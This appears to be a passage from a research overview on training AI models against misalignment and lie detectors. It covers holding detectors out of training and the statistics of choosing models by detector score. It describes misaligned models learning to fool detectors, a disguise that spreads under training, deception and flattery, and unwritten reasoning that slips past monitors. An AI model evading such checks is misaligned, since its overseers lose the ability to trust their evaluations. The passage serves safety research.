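Training a model to do better on particular tests can also improve its behavior outside them, though. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The agents tried to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once while preserving the model's general ability. Their strongest methods also reduced failures on a benchmark they had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks may have helped, because a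 trick that works on one is less likely to work on all of them. These results are for the strongest methods, so a typical one may carry over less well.

### Should some detectors stay out of training?

Since training on a detector's score can make the detector less informative, some researchers want to keep certain detectors out of training and use them only to check the finished model. The post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues for this with a numerical example. Suppose 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model (one that behaves as intended), and a detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, it passes 90 of the 100 aligned ones and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

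A developer can keep that 50% chance by discarding every model that fails and starting again with another method. If the developer instead trains on the detector's score and misaligned models can easily learn to pass, nearly every model will pass and the chance will stay near 10%.

A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on the detector might also make more of the models aligned. By Bayes' rule,

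odds of alignment after passing = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models).

Training on the detector's score can increase the share of aligned models while making the detector less useful. If the share rose from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than by holding the detector out of training, even if every model then passed and the detector became useless. If the share rose only to 30%, holding the detector out would have been better.

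Starting again is also expensive. In the example, only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs five to six training runs on average. In the reply's hypothetical, each run costs $10 billion. A company that can afford only one run may care more about improving its chances on the first attempt than about keeping a reliable test.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* also allows for training against detectors, and says it is more useful the more robust the detector is. The lie-detector results support this, since training with the detector that caught 95% of lies produced a mostly honest model. But developers measure a detector's accuracy on lies they have already collected, and the model may learn new ones during training. Even Cundy and Gleave, who conclude that training with an accurate detector can work, recommend keeping other monitors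 out of training to check whether the model has adapted.

A developer could follow that advice by training on one detector and holding back another, as the Predict-Detect method hides half of its features from attackers. The second detector is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both were trained on the same labelled lies and use the same activations, a phrasing that evades one will probably evade the other.

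Replacing a detector that training has made unreliable may also become harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that check written reasoning will therefore miss more, and developers will depend more on detectors that use activations.

### Choosing between models is also a form of pressure

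A held-out detector still influences which model the developer releases. Suppose one training run in 100 produces a misaligned model that fools the detector. If a developer trains ten models and releases the one with the best score, there is about a 10% chance that the ten include such a model. That is higher than the 1% chance from a single run, but selecting on the score still has a much weaker effect than training on it, which in the earlier example raised the use of a disguise from one answer in 1,000 to 98% of answers.

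Repeated attempts are riskier when the methods resemble each other. A commenter on the first post points out that alignment may be easy, so that many methods work, or hard, so that almost none do. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance that all of a developer's methods work and a 90% chance that none do. If the first model passes the detector, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. But if the first fails and the second passes, that chance is only 10%, and if the third is the first to pass, it is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will release an aligned one only 10% of the time, the same as without a detector.

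Each failure is therefore evidence against the methods not yet tried, and the developer has to count the failures when judging the model that finally passes. The reply recommends using a good detector on trial runs to learn which methods to abandon, instead of picking new ones at random until a model passes.

The same caution applies to a team that compares many versions of its training data on one test. Kutasov and colleagues did this with their dilemmas, and describe trying many datasets as one of the most important parts of their work. Even if the chosen version contained no dilemmas like those in the test, its score could be low partly because it was picked as the lowest of many. A second test that played no part in the choice would give a fairer estimate.
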